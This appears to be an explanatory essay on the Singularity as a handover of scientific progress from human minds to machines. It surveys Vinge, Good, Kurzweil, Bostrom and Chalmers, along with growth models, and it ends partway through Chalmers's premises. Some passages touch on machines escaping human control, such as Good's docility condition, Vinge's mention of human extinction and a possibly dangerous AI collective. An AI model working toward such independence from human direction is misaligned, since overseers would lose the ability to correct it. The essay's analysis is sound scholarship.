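# The Singularity as a handover of progress from human minds to machine intelligence: the argument and its critics

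## What is the Singularity, and where did the idea come from?

The Singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over scientific and technical progress, and people's earlier ways of predicting the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the prediction its best-known form at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that progress "will be much more rapid" once "greater-than-human intelligence" drives it. He saw no reason why this progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, at ever shorter intervals.

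So far people have led the work of discovery and invention. They choose the problems, think up the theories, design the experiments and judge the results, with instruments and computers to help. If Vinge is right, minds better than theirs would lead this work after the Singularity, and the pace of discovery would depend on how fast those minds think. This handover is a separate claim from the great acceleration expected to follow it, and someone could accept either without the other.

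### From an obituary to a bestseller

The worry that machines might out-think people is older than computers. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found it in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, the first precursor he listed in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg, 2011). The word "singularity" came later. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, he recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

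Ulam offered this as a one-sentence summary of a conversation, without dating it or saying who said what, though later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own prediction. Neither this sentence nor the one before it mentions thinking machines. In the earlier sentence, Ulam described a quite different worry of von Neumann's, that civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that its present curiosities might cease.

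The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, which Vinge and Sandberg both date to 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, the first such machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers use the term superintelligence for an intelligence far beyond the best human minds.

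An intelligence explosion now means a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves or build better successors. This process need not produce an explosion, because systems might go on improving themselves for decades with smaller and smaller gains. Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most of his paper is a theory of the brain and of meaning, because he thought the machine's designers would first have to understand more about human thought or the human brain.

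Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, reproduces a 2001 interview in which he said that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he described a short column published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He had noticed the problem as a novelist. He wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, or the world would no longer be intelligible.

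By 1993 Vinge had read Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, and he thought von Neumann was still describing ordinary technical progress that had become very fast. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In the 2001 interview he said the future would be unknowable because the "creative impetus would not be from us". This is closer to the idea of a handover than anything in Ulam or in the talk of exponential curves, because acceleration alone would leave people in charge.

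Two other writers did much to spread the idea. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would eventually surpass it. Vinge drew on Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He based his case on long records of improving technology, which he used to date the Singularity to 2045. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it was already under way.

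### Four routes, only one of them through AI

The phrase "machine intelligence" covers only part of what Vinge had in mind. He named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
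- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, which had improved so steadily for decades that Vinge expected one of the routes to succeed within thirty years. The number of routes also gave him confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. But that reasoning holds only to the extent that the routes fail independently, and by his own account, stalled hardware would hold back three of the four.

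He called the second and third routes intelligence amplification, by which he meant raising human ability with tools, networks or biology instead of building separate machine minds. He thought this was very likely easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain, and building on that should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one from nothing. He also thought the process had already begun, largely unnoticed. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

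The projects he proposed were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, and office networks that would make a group more effective than its members. He wanted decision-support software that took guidance from its user as well as giving answers. He thought the Internet was the fastest-moving item on his list, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His most ambitious proposals were electrodes in the optic nerve and experiments that would give animal embryos access to simulated neural structures as their brains developed.

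Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer way, but he admitted that he could not show it. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of the NASA paper, he warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". He reasoned that people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Amplification complicates the idea of a handover. If a network of people and computers makes the discoveries, human minds still contribute to them, so it is hard to say that progress has passed to something else. Only in the first route do machines clearly take over from people. Vinge's Singularity is therefore broader than a handover to machines and could happen without one.

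### Leaving the stage, or merging with the machines

Vinge and Kurzweil differ most visibly on what happens to people afterwards. Vinge wrote of "the passing of humankind from center stage". He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be people's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He considered human extinction a possible outcome, though not the most frightening one. He also imagined a world that kept minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them only for signal processing.

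Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines. His 2005 book is subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*, and his 2024 book *When We Merge with AI*. He predicts that people will connect their brains to computers and that the non-biological part of their thinking will grow until it makes up nearly all of it. He still calls the result human because he defines the species by its habit of reaching past its present limits. In his view, people would not be handing progress over to a separate intelligence.

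Vinge's and Kurzweil's views are closer than they look. Like Kurzweil, Vinge thought the best possible outcome was for humans to become their own successors, but he doubted that the successor would still be the same person. A mind would have to grow to live for ever, he wrote, because otherwise it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. But a mind that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with what it used to be. Kurzweil counts that later being as human, while Vinge was unsure whether anyone should. Merging with machines would still be a handover if the non-biological part of each mind ended up doing nearly all the thinking, because machinery inside people's heads would then have the leading part in progress.

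### Three schools and nine meanings

Because so many people used the word, it soon stood for several different predictions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The *accelerating change* school, in which he placed Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

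Vinge represents the *event horizon* view. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far and that technology will soon improve on those brains, making the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and says that only someone who plays at its level can predict its moves.

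The third school, the *intelligence explosion*, is that of Good and Yudkowsky. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.5, the process would die out after about two improvements in total, including the first. If it were 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would produce more than a hundred.

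Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and no longer follow Moore's law. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though he did not spell this out, because saying that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits already predicts something about what lies beyond the horizon.

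The schools do conflict, so the common argument that takes its date from Kurzweil's curves and its dramatic outcome from Good's feedback loop is inconsistent. It is less clear which people belong to which school. Vinge called superhumanity "the essence" of the Singularity, but a few pages later he said the same of the "intellectual runaway", an idea from Good's school. The strong event horizon claim also goes further than the chess example supports, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

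Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine definitions from the literature and complained that writers conflated them. The last column of the table below marks which of them require minds that surpass people's.

| Meaning | What happens | Needs minds beyond the human? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
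| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | One possible cause; rapid change is the other |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old | Only in some versions |
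| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date | No |

Two of the nine meanings require superhuman minds outright. Evidence that technology has been accelerating supports the first meaning and perhaps the second, but it doesn't address the claim that progress will pass to machines. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of what most people understand by the Singularity, because growth slows after it.

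Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg formalised a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate. For a long time machines are far below people, and observers hardly notice their progress because they are bad at telling one low level from another. Machine intelligence then passes through the narrow range of human ability and keeps rising, which looks like a sudden leap even though the rate hasn't changed.

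### Fast growth and infinite growth

Exponential growth and growth toward a singularity are mathematically different in kind. An exponentially growing quantity multiplies by a fixed factor in every equal stretch of time. If it doubles every ten years, it is 1,024 times larger after a century, but it remains finite at every date, and no point on its curve is special. In growth toward a finite-time singularity, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first takes ten years, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, and the quantity passes any given finite number before the twenty years are up.

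One equation covers both cases. Let X be the stock of knowledge and let it grow at the rate

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1 the growth is exponential. With any value above 1, X becomes infinite at a definite date, and φ = 2 gives the halving pattern just described. Below 1 the growth is slower than exponential. Much of the argument over the Singularity is, in effect, an argument over the size of φ.

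Vinge gave no equation in 1993, but Moravec later tried to supply one. He supposed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. If a constant number of people do the research unaided, knowledge grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and both knowledge and speed become infinite at a fixed date. If people and computers both do the research, knowledge grows almost linearly for a long time and then shoots upwards.

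Moravec recognized that his assumption about speed was probably far too generous and tried milder ones, many of which still led to infinity. The result depends heavily on the details, as two examples from Sandberg show. If knowledge grows at the rate X(1 + log X), the growth is extraordinarily fast but never infinite, whereas if the logarithm is squared, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Discussing these equations with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil thought infinite information unlikely enough that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, so by his own mathematics the Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

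Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had worked on the problem earlier, in 1985. His model starts when machines come close to human ability in computer science. From then on, money can buy artificial researchers, and computing gets cheaper faster as the total community of human and artificial researchers grows. Sandberg calculates that in this model the community becomes infinite after about eleven years at one level of spending and after about twenty-one years at a tenth of that level. Cutting spending tenfold less than doubles the wait because most of the growth comes from the feedback between cheaper computing and a larger research community.

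Such models can be useful even to people who don't believe in the infinity, and Sandberg doubted that more than a handful do. The standard cautionary example is about population. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, calculated that if humanity kept growing as it had for two thousand years, its numbers would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not mean this literally, as Time reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. The equation fit a long stretch of history rather well, but population growth departed from it from about 1970. Sandberg compared such models to theories of gravity, in which infinities mark the limits of the theory but do not make it worthless elsewhere. An infinity in a growth model is a sign that some other factor will take over before the date arrives, but the model cannot identify that factor.

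In all of these equations, more knowledge or more computing is assumed to yield better researchers at some steady rate. None of them describes how a mind makes a more intelligent mind. Sandberg found a "notable lack of models" of that step when he surveyed the field in 2009, and he thought it might be both the most important and the hardest problem in the subject.

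## What would it mean for progress to pass from people to machines?

Nearly all research today is joint work between people and machines, like the mixed case in Moravec's growth equations. A chemist looking for a new catalyst may have software propose a thousand molecules and robots test fifty of them. A statistics package ranks the results, and then she decides which molecule to pursue. Someone who told her that machines were taking over her research could mean at least three things:

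- Machines do most of the work. To apply this *share* reading, someone has to count the contributions and compare them.
- The research would continue without people. This *independence* reading is about what would happen if the people stopped.
- Machines choose the problems and judge the results. On this *direction* reading, what matters is who decides which work to do and whether it succeeded.

Machines could take over progress in three senses. They might do most of the work, be able to carry on without people, or decide what to work on. A daughter who takes over her father's workshop usually does all three, but machines could easily do one without the others. At a weather-forecasting centre, supercomputers do almost all the arithmetic, but meteorologists still direct the work by choosing the equations and checking the forecasts. Conversely, a program could direct human technicians who do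 most of the work, assigning their experiments and using the results to decide what they should try next. Machines that could carry on alone might also still work from a list of problems that people draw up each year. An observer would not see their independence, because it depends on what they would do if the list stopped coming.

Progress "without people" can mean progress without human researchers or without any human beings. The second is much harder to achieve, because machines would have to replace workers across the whole economy, not just in science. A laboratory needs electricity, chips, spare parts and building repairs, so machines that could replace every scientist might still stop within days if power station staff stopped working.

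### What Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil had in mind

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people *need* make. The word "need" implies the independence reading, in which people could go on inventing, much as they go on playing chess, but progress would no longer depend on them. His forecast does not settle who would do most of the inventing. It also requires that the machine be docile, and if that condition holds, people could keep control and direct at least some of the progress.

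Vinge did not define what it means for an intelligence to "drive" progress, but he offered an analogy. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Natural selection continued, but most of the useful trials came to take place in human minds. This analogy is closest to the share reading. Vinge also expected the share to shift gradually before the handover, as automation took over higher-level jobs and left truly productive work to a "steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He said the prediction might fail if people could not automate the design of computer hardware, because the hardware would then stop improving. For Vinge, then, automating design work matters more than automating work in general.

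The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more exact. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he modelled the growth of a machine's intelligence with the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Some of this effort comes from the system itself. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions", a definition from his book quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the chapter.

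Some invented numbers show what happens there. Suppose that outside researchers supply 10 units of effort a year, that the system supplies as many units as it has points of intelligence, and that recalcitrance stays at 10. A system with no intelligence at all improves by 10/10, or 1 point a year. By the time it has 10 points it is contributing as much as the researchers, and it improves by 20/10, or 2 points a year. This is crossover, and it takes about seven years to reach. The next 10 points take about four. At 90 points the system supplies nine tenths of the effort and gains 10 points a year. The growth gets steadily faster throughout, and nothing special happens to the curve at 10 points. Crossover marks a change in where the effort comes from, and in this example nobody could find it by looking at the speed of improvement alone. (If recalcitrance rose as well, growth would be slower,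 and whether it does is the subject of the dispute over diminishing returns.)

Crossover is a version of the share reading, with the threshold at one half, but it is narrower than a handover of progress because it concerns only the improvement of a single system. An AI might pass crossover while people still made most of the advances in medicine. It might also still depend on people, because a system that supplies 60 per cent of the effort may be unable to do anything useful without the other 40. Bostrom's curve also marks a later milestone, at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

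*Superintelligence 6* suggests rewording crossover as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In the post's example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend half a per cent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvements arrive only 1.0005 times as fast, and there is almost no feedback loop. If Google also organised its employees' thoughts, arranged their meals and drove their cars, and then made all of these services 10 per cent better at once, its staff might become almost 10 per cent more productive. On the post's wording, Google would then have reached crossover.

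This makes the feedback easy to picture but leaves out the handover, because Google's staff are people in both versions. Under the new wording, a project could pass crossover even if people did all its thinking, as long as the project's own products made them more effective. The post also reports a related question from the economist Robin Hanson, who asks why the argument for an explosion does not apply to other tools that help to improve themselves. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself.

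The wording also leaves unclear what counts as an outside input. An AI project runs on chips, electricity and textbooks that the rest of the world produces. Its own products would outweigh these only if it became more useful to itself than everyone else put together. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* notes that the effort going into particular projects increases all the time, yet none has come to rival the world in this way. This suggests that extra money and attention wouldn't be enough for an AI project to do so, though it doesn't show that one couldn't.

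The share reading still applies to Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, because one can ask how much of a person's thinking is non-biological. The independence reading is harder to apply, since the people who would have to be removed have the machines in their heads. One could ask whether the non-biological part would keep thinking if the biological part stopped. The answer might be no if all of the person's aims were in the biological part, even if the non-biological part did 99 per cent of the thinking.

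### When both inputs are indispensable

A simple formula makes that possibility precise. Imagine a laboratory whose results depend on both kinds of work:

output = √(human work × machine work)

Economists often use functions of this form when output requires both inputs. With 1 unit of human work and 100 units of machine work, output is √(1 × 100) = 10. Here are four reasonable ways to measure how much each input matters.

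| Question | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the units of work do they supply? | 1% | 99% |
| How much output disappears if they leave? | All 10 | All 10 |
| How much does output rise if their work doubles? | 4.1, to about 14.1 | 4.1, to about 14.1 |
| How much does output rise with one more unit of their work? | 4.1 | 0.05 |

Machines drive the laboratory under the first test, and neither side matters more under the second and third. Under the fourth, an extra unit of human work is worth about eighty times as much as an extra unit of machine work. A fifth test could be which side accounts for growth in output. If the laboratory used to have 25 units of machine work and the human work has not changed, output has doubled from 5 to 10, and machines account for the whole increase. Two people could agree on all of these figures and still disagree about who drives the work, because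 the answer depends on which test they use.

Machines' share of the work can also rise without making research any less dependent on people. If the laboratory has a million units of machine work, its output rises to 1,000 and machines supply 99.9999 per cent of the units, but without people its output is still zero. AI's share of research, however high, therefore cannot establish that research would continue without people.

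If output is instead the sum of human work and machine work, the laboratory produces 101 and would still produce 100 after the people left. In that case, a machine share of 99 per cent does mean that people are nearly dispensable. Real research probably lies between the two formulas, because machines can replace people at some tasks and not at others. Most of the disagreement is about the tasks that remain for people.

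Suppose the original laboratory acquires another 100 units of machines, which can do the people's part of the work but only a hundredth as well, so that together they are worth 1 unit of human work. With the people still there, the human part amounts to 2 units and output is √(2 × 100), or about 14.1. If the people leave, output falls only to 10. The laboratory once depended entirely on people, but would now lose only 29 per cent of its output without them, even though the new machines are very bad at the job. So independence from people may arrive suddenly, once machines can do the last human tasks at all, and well before they do them as well as people. But the calculation assumes that quantity can replace quality. That is plausible for searching through candidate molecules, but much less so for deciding which problem is worth a decade of work, because a hundred poor judges may not choose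 as well as one good judge.

### The objection that progress was never ours to hand over

Several critics reject the division between people and machines used so far, because it assumes that people once made progress alone. They argue that if progress has always come from minds together with tools, books and other people, then it never belonged to human minds alone and they cannot hand it over.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers supplied one basis for this in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook of things he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address is among his beliefs even before he looks it up, and his mind extends beyond his skull. If they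 are right, the chemist's software may be part of her mind, provided that she relies on it as constantly and trustingly as Otto relies on his notebook. Better software would then enlarge her mind, and nothing would pass from her to a machine.

The argument works well for memory but is weaker on the things that matter for direction. *Non dualism*, which goes on to treat mind as a property of all minimally active matter, points out that Otto doesn't seem to hand his desires or intentions to the notebook. He wants to go to the museum, and the notebook helps him get there. A program that chose the chemist's problems for her would do something Otto's notebook never does, so calling it an extension of her mind would need a further argument.

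In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a human brain can achieve little by itself and that most human intelligence sits outside brains, in language, books, tools and institutions. On this view, civilisation as a whole improves itself, and has done so for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. An AI that rewrote its own code would be improving one component of a much larger system. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet said that the case for an explosion depends on an implicit definition of intelligence. His essay didn't need the word "impossibility", though. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title.

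In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) later drew the distinction Chollet relied on, separating intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. Human intelligence in this sense has not changed much, so the enormous growth in what people can do must have come mostly from techne. Good's argument starts from a machine that is more intelligent than any individual. But if individual intelligence contributed only modestly to past progress, such a machine would not obviously speed up progress a great deal.

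Science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a New Yorker essay of March 2021. He argued that people born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as people today, but that people today can draw on ten thousand years of inventions, many of which are tools for thinking. Arabic numerals, for example, make multiplication far easier than Roman numerals do, without requiring the person to be more intelligent. Chiang concluded that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation, not in individuals. In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries thought that one mistaken assumption undermined the whole essay, but mostly agreed with Chiang on this point.

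Francis Heylighen (2012) went further than either of them in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, a reply to a 2010 article in which Chalmers argued that a singularity is a serious possibility. Heylighen held that intelligence depends on rich contact with the outside world through senses and movement, so it cannot develop in a closed system. He thought superhuman intelligence might emerge, but only in a distributed form, as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. Because people would be part of it, the Global Brain closely resembles the computer networks that Vinge thought might "wake up" together with their users.

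The objection also has a political version. The computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism" and observed that they owe much of their influence to powerful technologies made by people, many of whom hold those beliefs. He denies that technology creates itself. In a later piece for the website Edge, he gave the example of translation. Translation programs depend on texts that human translators write, but people describe the translators as "helping the AI", and whoever runs the computers makes the money. He compared this to telling labourers that their pyramid serves a god when in practice it serves an elite. Scientific American's *The Wisdom of the Hive* reports that he regards the Singularity as a new religion.

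### A joint process can still change hands

The critics are right that people never made progress by thought alone, but a handover is still possible. Ships needed a crew both before and after engines replaced sails, yet their propulsion came from coal instead of wind. Similarly, a founder can hand over her company even if her employees always did most of the work. In both cases the process was joint before and after the handover, but one part of it had a new source.

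In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2009), one reader complained that the tactic of redefining people as "always already cyborg" displaces the question about superintelligent machines without answering it. The complaint is fair, because even if people and their tools have always formed a single system, one can still ask whether people will keep the same place in it. Chalmers saw no conflict between extended minds and superhuman intelligence. In *Introduction*, which presents the replies to Chalmers's article, Awret (2012) noted that Chalmers counted brains in a rapidly improving environment, with minds extended by it, among the possible routes beyond human intelligence.

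The objection weakens the share reading more than the others. There is no agreed way to measure contributions to a discovery, as there is for a ship's propulsion. To say that machines did 80 per cent of the work, someone has to decide how much credit goes to the telescope, the statistics textbook and the translators whose sentences trained the program. That decision can easily go wrong, as in Lanier's example, where work that people did a few years earlier is counted as machine work. The claim that human minds used to account for all progress and will soon account for little of it therefore fails. A narrower claim can still hold, such as that programs now write most of the lines of code at some company, because it concerns one task and applies one counting rule throughout.

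The direction reading is more defensible. Funding panels, journals, fashions and the available instruments all affect which problems scientists choose, but people sit on the panels and edit the journals. If programs took those seats and their decisions stood without human review, the direction of science would have passed to machines, however collective it had been before. Heylighen suggested that a lack of values could hold back an intelligence explosion. A system with no stake in anything might have no basis for preferring one problem to another. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

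### Could machines have a civilisation of their own?

Chollet and Chiang base their arguments on individuals' dependence on civilisation, but the handover claim does not require a single machine. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) held that it matters little whether the machine is one agency or a hundred agents. A large population of AI systems could divide up problems, write papers for one another, keep libraries and build on earlier results, all of which make a civilisation more capable than its members. In *Link (+ scattered notes)*, the blogger aqsalose liked Chollet's idea that intelligence is a collaborative product, but argued that it excludes only a lone superintelligent agent that appears from nowhere, and that a superhuman collective might still be dangerous.

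MIRI's reply is less persuasive about where ability comes from. Chollet complained that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. MIRI answered that this is "A good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee," and that the civilisation of 2017 would seem to have magic to people in 1517. The first comparison is between different brains, but five centuries are too short for human brains to have changed much, so the second supports Chollet's view of where ability comes from. Together the comparisons suggest that better minds and a more advanced civilisation can each produce vast gains, but neither shows how much a better mind could do if the civilisation stayed the same.

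Chiang had anticipated the idea of a machine population. He observed that only one person in several thousand gets a doctorate in physics, so it might take several thousand programs of human ability to obtain one that could do a physicist's work. This may be a reasonable estimate of how many programs it would take to get the first artificial physicist, but it is less convincing for the second, because the owners of the first could run as many copies as they had computers for. The copies might all share the same blind spots, however, and a civilisation of identical physicists would lack the variety that helps human scientists correct one another's mistakes. Chiang and his critics disagree about how much that variety matters.

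Chalmers gave Heylighen much the same answer about bodies and surroundings. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can give AI systems robotic bodies and the company of other intelligent systems, or use more computing power to simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. His rough estimate was good simulations of individual brain cells by the end of this century, another century for the brain's remaining structure, and then "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions". Heylighen would say that this is still too optimistic, since he doubts that anyone can simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years. His doubt is about simulation, so it has less force against machines that work in the real world, with cameras, laboratories and feedback from failed experiments.

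Robin Hanson thought the point about civilisation made the whole argument unremarkable. He preferred to measure collective feats of thinking rather than the ability of single systems, and he noted that human intelligence is already growing without AI. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture develops as well. He argued that, given enough time, these trends would take people arbitrarily far. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored time. At three points a decade, three hundred years would bring 90 points, a large gain, but far smaller than the gap between people and mice that Chalmers had in mind. Cultural growth may already have produced a gap of that size, but it took about 100,000 years. Chalmers's reply works, but it changes what is at stake. If civilisation already improves itself, the special claim about machines is that they would do it much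 faster or without people.

The last of these, the independence reading, is about what would happen after people left, so the history of human tool use cannot refute it. Suppose Lanier is right that every translation program is built on the work of human translators. If the translators all retired tomorrow, their texts would still exist and the programs would go on working, though they would fall behind as the language changed unless they could learn new usage from some other source. Only this continuing need for human work counts against independence, not the use of work people have already done. A scientist learned nearly everything she knows from her teachers, many of them dead, and she can make discoveries without them.

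If Chollet is right that most of what produces progress lies outside any single mind, independence from people would be harder to achieve. A machine that outperformed every human scientist would replace only a small part of what produces progress. Other machines would also have to check results, train newcomers, build instruments and, for complete independence, run the mines and the power grid. If any one of these were missing, progress might stop.

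## Why would machine intelligence speed up progress?

A handover would speed up research only if the machines outnumbered the scientists they replaced or worked better than them. Vinge, Good and Chalmers each gave reasons to expect much faster progress. Vinge pointed to the evolution of the human mind, which solves problems much faster than natural selection does. Good argued that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones. Chalmers broke Good's argument into separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

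### Vinge's analogy with evolution

Vinge wrote that in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", whereas people can run trials in their heads. If winters become colder, for example, a species adapts because animals with thicker fur survive more often, and thick fur takes many generations to spread through most of the population. A person can imagine three kinds of coat, see that two would let the wind in, and sew the third by evening. Machines could run such trials much faster still, and Vinge expected the resulting change to be as great as the difference between people and other animals.

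The analogy offers a mechanism for faster progress as well as a precedent. If progress comes from trying things and keeping what works, then anything that reduces the time or resources needed for each trial should speed it up.

But an imagined trial is useful only if it is accurate. If nobody knows enough about livers, thinking faster will not reveal whether a new drug damages them. Suppose a research project needs one month of thinking and one month of laboratory work. A machine that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in under three seconds, but the laboratory work still takes a month, so the research only doubles in speed. The machine might do better by using its extra thought to choose more informative experiments, and the gain could be enormous in mathematics, where there is little to wait for. The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect faster progress, but the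 amount would vary greatly between fields.

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks in ways people cannot. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. His analogy with evolution is mostly about speed, so it supports weak superhumanity better than strong. He turned to Good to explain where better minds would come from.

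### Good's recursion

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers added a step that Good left implicit, which is that if people designed the first such machine, it could design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, to the one it designs, and so on. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

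The first round follows almost by definition, because Good included design ability in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. But he compared the machine with "any man however clever", and no single person designs a modern computer chip. A machine that outdid each of a thousand engineers might still not outdo all of them working together. Its owners could easily close this gap by running a thousand copies or waiting for a more capable model.

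Later rounds are harder to justify. Good defined the machine by comparing it with people, and his definition doesn't specify how much better each machine will be at designing than the one before. Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale and build a machine with 150. That machine builds one with 175, which builds one with 187.5, and each gain is half the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none ever reaches 200, so the improvement never ends but there is no explosion. Good needed a further assumption about the size of the steps, and Chalmers's main contribution was to state one.

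### Chalmers's three premises

In his 2010 article, Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

His argument then has three premises:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
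2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

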